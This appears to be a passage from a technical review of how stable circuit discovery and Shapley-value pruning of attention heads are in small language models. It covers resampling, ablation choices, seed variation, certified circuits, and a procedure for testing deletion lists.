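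Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested three small language models on up to three tasks: making verbs agree with their subjects, naming the person who receives something, and giving a year later than one in the prompt. To see how much the circuits (sets of connections between parts of the model) depended on the examples, they made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and used each to find a circuit. The average Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between circuits, was 0.561 for these datasets, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. For circuits of equal size, 0.561 means that two circuits share about 72% of their connections, and 0.790 means about 88%.

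Resampling the same data changed the circuits more than generating new data did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts. But a newly generated dataset of the same size also contains different examples, so it should add at least as much sampling noise. The result may come from another difference between the set-ups. For instance, the paraphrasing average leaves out the verb task.

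Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With the fast gradient approximations that most circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Shapley estimates from actual ablations avoid the gradient error but still vary between inputs.

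A better scoring method can reduce the problem. The usual method scores each connection by adding up gradients as the input moves in small steps from one sentence to an altered version, giving every step the same weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weighted each step by how much the connection's signal changes in it. On four subsets of 1,000 sentences, the new method's circuits overlapped as much as the usual method's or more. So a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the model has no stable circuit.

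### Voting over subsets of the examples

One remedy is to keep only the parts that many subsets of the data agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a guarantee:

1. Draw 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with probability $p$.
2. Search for a circuit on each subset with any existing method.
3. Count how often each part makes the circuit.
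4. Mark a part "in" if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and "out" if the share against it is. Otherwise abstain.

With 99.9% confidence, every part marked in or out keeps its mark after any $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For image networks, Anani and colleagues use $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Raising $r$ to 5 with the same threshold would require omitting about 89% of the examples each time, leaving about 58 of Held and Yang's 512. Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59 with larger datasets, but that is still fewer than the 512 edits it could take to replace an entire scoring set of 512 examples. The guarantee also assumes a fixed network, so it doesn't cover retraining.

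The same vote would work for Shapley values, if it were on whether a head is negative rather than whether a part is in the circuit. It would need little extra computation, because every evaluation already shows which examples the network gets right. A program that stores these results can recalculate the values for any subset of the examples without running the network again. For 250 orders of 144 heads and 512 examples, that is about 18 million yes-or-no results, or a little over 2 megabytes. This only works if the score is an average over examples and the sampling doesn't stop or change course because of the scores.

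Anani and colleagues also claim that the unstable parts are harmful, which would matter a great deal for pruning. Their certified circuits in ResNet-101, an image network, correctly classified images of their own class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. However, the test used only images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a harder set of photographs, the score rose from 7% for the full network to 94% for the certified circuits, but a bias towards the right class could explain much of that gain. The experiment is better evidence that voting gives smaller and more repeatable circuits, since certified circuits generally overlapped more when Anani and colleagues repeated the search on different kinds of images.

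### A different task or way of asking

For English, Held and Yang found four attention heads with negative Shapley values on language inference and none on part-of-speech tagging. But they fine-tuned XLM-R separately for each task, so the weights changed along with the score. Isolating the effect of the score would require computing both sets of values on the same weights.

Ghorbani and Zou kept Inception-v3's weights fixed and ranked its filters by how much they contributed to recognizing one class, such as zebras. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, so the class lists had to differ from the general one. After they removed the top 40 filters for a class, the network was much worse at recognizing that class. The experiment shows that some filters matter especially for one class, but it doesn't measure how much the full ranking changes when a different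 performance score is used.

Changing the wording of a sentence can also change the circuit found. For the verb task, Wu and colleagues built 1,000 sentences from several templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks and in a second model. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs when the same intervention was applied to another sentence.

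This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between sentences, and they didn't paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues' clearest example comes from.

If the scoring set contains only one kind of phrasing, Shapley pruning can mark a head as harmful when the model needs it for another kind. Testing on more sentences with the same kind of phrasing wouldn't reveal the mistake.

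### A different ablation method

Held and Yang set heads to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou fix filters at their average output. Neither result shows whether the same heads or filters would still have negative Shapley values under the other method.

Shapley values could easily change sign if removing a unit means fixing its output at the average instead of setting it to zero. Suppose a head's average output raises accuracy by 3 points because later layers rely on that constant signal, while the head's variation from input to input lowers accuracy by 1 point. Setting the head to zero then lowers accuracy by 2 points, so the head looks useful, but fixing its output at the average raises accuracy by 1 point, so the head looks harmful. Both measurements are correct, and the best repair is to replace the head with a constant. An engineer should therefore compute the values with the same operation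 that will later remove the unit.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct depend on what replaces a connection's signal. The replacement was the signal's average, a separate average for each position in the text, or the signal's value on an altered sentence. The table shows comparisons in which only the replacement changed. The number of shared connections is calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

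| Task | Replacements compared | Connections in each circuit | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Average; altered sentence | 28; 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Later year | Average; average by position | 28; 33 | 14 | 0.298 |
| Recipient | Average; average by position | 7; 6 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Recipient | Altered sentence; average by position | 7; 6 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Verb agreement | Average; altered sentence | 24; 25 | 24 | 0.960 |
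| Verb agreement | Altered sentence; average by position | 25; 22 | 21 | 0.808 |

In the first row, all 16 connections in the smaller circuit are also in the larger one, so the two methods differ on how many connections to keep, not on which matter most. In the second row, they differ on which connections to keep, since each circuit contains many that the other lacks.

The other four rows are harder to interpret. On the recipient and verb tasks, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. They capture so little of the model's behaviour that comparing them with each other reveals little about the parts that produce it.

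### Retraining from another seed

A label such as "head 5 of layer 6" only gives a head's position. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. Two networks with different starting weights could therefore learn the same head in different positions. One network might also split that head's function across several heads, so the other network's head would have no match.

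Attention heads can keep their attention patterns when training continues from existing weights. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined a language model with 124 million parameters whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed a test for continuing repeated sequences before and after the switch, giving a Jaccard index of 1. This is a mild test of stability because both collections are English web text, the second phase was short, and Xu identified the heads by where they attend rather than by their effect on a score.

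Fine-tuned copies of XLM-R also start from the same weights, so it makes sense to compare their heads by position. Held and Yang cite a 2020 study by Prasanna and colleagues to say that pruning with repeated fine-tuning is unstable, because many different subnetworks can do equally well once trained. They contrast this with the consistency of their own Shapley values. But they kept the fine-tuned weights fixed, which removes the source of that instability, so we can't tell from their results whether the same heads would have negative values after fine-tuning XLM-R again.

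In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with different seeds, making 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer design. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth, where 1 means the patterns are the same.

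In the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Held and Yang's best example of a harmful head is in that range, in layer six of XLM-R's 12. XLM-R is a different kind of transformer, though, so the pattern may not apply to it.

Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard training algorithm, with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads in the deeper models considerably more similar across seeds, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text.

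These similarities may overstate how well heads in different copies correspond. Several heads in one copy can have the same best match in another. Good matches are also easier to find in early and late layers, where Bali and colleagues found that heads resemble one another. Finally, two heads can attend to the same words but pass on different information, so a harmful head's closest match may be harmless.

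Bali and colleagues found more agreement in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Networks trained with different seeds may therefore compute similar intermediate results even though their individual heads contribute differently. Shapley values measure those contributions, so they could differ a lot between two networks that behave almost identically.

Xu's main experiment shows how differently copies of a model can divide work among their attention heads. Xu trained six copies of a model with eight layers and 128 heads to recall a code word from earlier in a text, then selected heads whose outputs had become much more varied during training. In one copy, the selected heads were four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. In the other five copies, all the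 selected heads were in the last three layers.

Xu also removed heads from one copy at the positions selected for another. Removing heads from copy A at copy B's positions had no effect. Removing heads from copy B at copy A's first-layer positions lowered accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing copy B's own selected heads. Xu concludes that both copies use the same four first-layer heads, although a caption in the paper says that removing another copy's heads has no effect. Supporting this conclusion would require a control that removes four other first-layer heads from copy B, but the reported control removes heads from its last two layers. Since head positions are arbitrary, copy B may depend on its first layer in general.

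### Testing a list before deleting it

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to delete units with negative values:

1. Choose the score, the ablation method and the deletion rule in advance. Set aside test examples, including some with different wording or from a different source.
2. Split the remaining examples into several scoring sets, such as five, and find the negative units on each. Repeat the calculation on one set with new random orders.
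3. Compute the Jaccard index for each pair of lists.
4. Keep the units that are negative on at least four of the five sets.
5. Delete these units together, and compare the result with deleting random sets that have the same number of units in each layer.
6. Measure the final change on the test examples.

Comparing the lists also shows what to improve. If new orders on the same examples give an average index of 0.9 but new examples give 0.5, the scoring sets are too small and more orders won't help. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. That threshold is strict for short lists, because two lists of six heads that share five have an index of only 5/7, or about 0.71. Even if every pair of lists shared at least five heads, more than 30% of the pairs would have to be identical for the average to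 exceed 0.8. For lists this short, reporting how often each head appears is more informative.

The random deletions need repeating because they can have large effects themselves, as they did on Chinese tagging. Xu recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or surprising, but considers one enough for the cases in the paper. One set seems too few for the model with 124 million parameters, where removing six selected heads lowered accuracy on repeated sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing a random set lowered it to 10.6%. Xu describes the first drop as about four times the second, but these figures give a ratio of 2.8, and another random set could easily change it.

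Five random sets give an idea of the spread, but they are too few to provide strong evidence. If the chosen units were no better than random ones, they would still beat all five sets one time in six, but they would beat 19 sets only one time in 20. Each extra set takes one evaluation of the network, which is far less computation than estimating the Shapley values.

The procedure can stop there for a single network that is already in use. A claim about a type of network requires repeating the whole procedure on copies trained from other seeds. The copies should then be compared on whether they have units with negative Shapley values and how much deleting those units helps on the test examples, since the units' positions may differ completely between copies.
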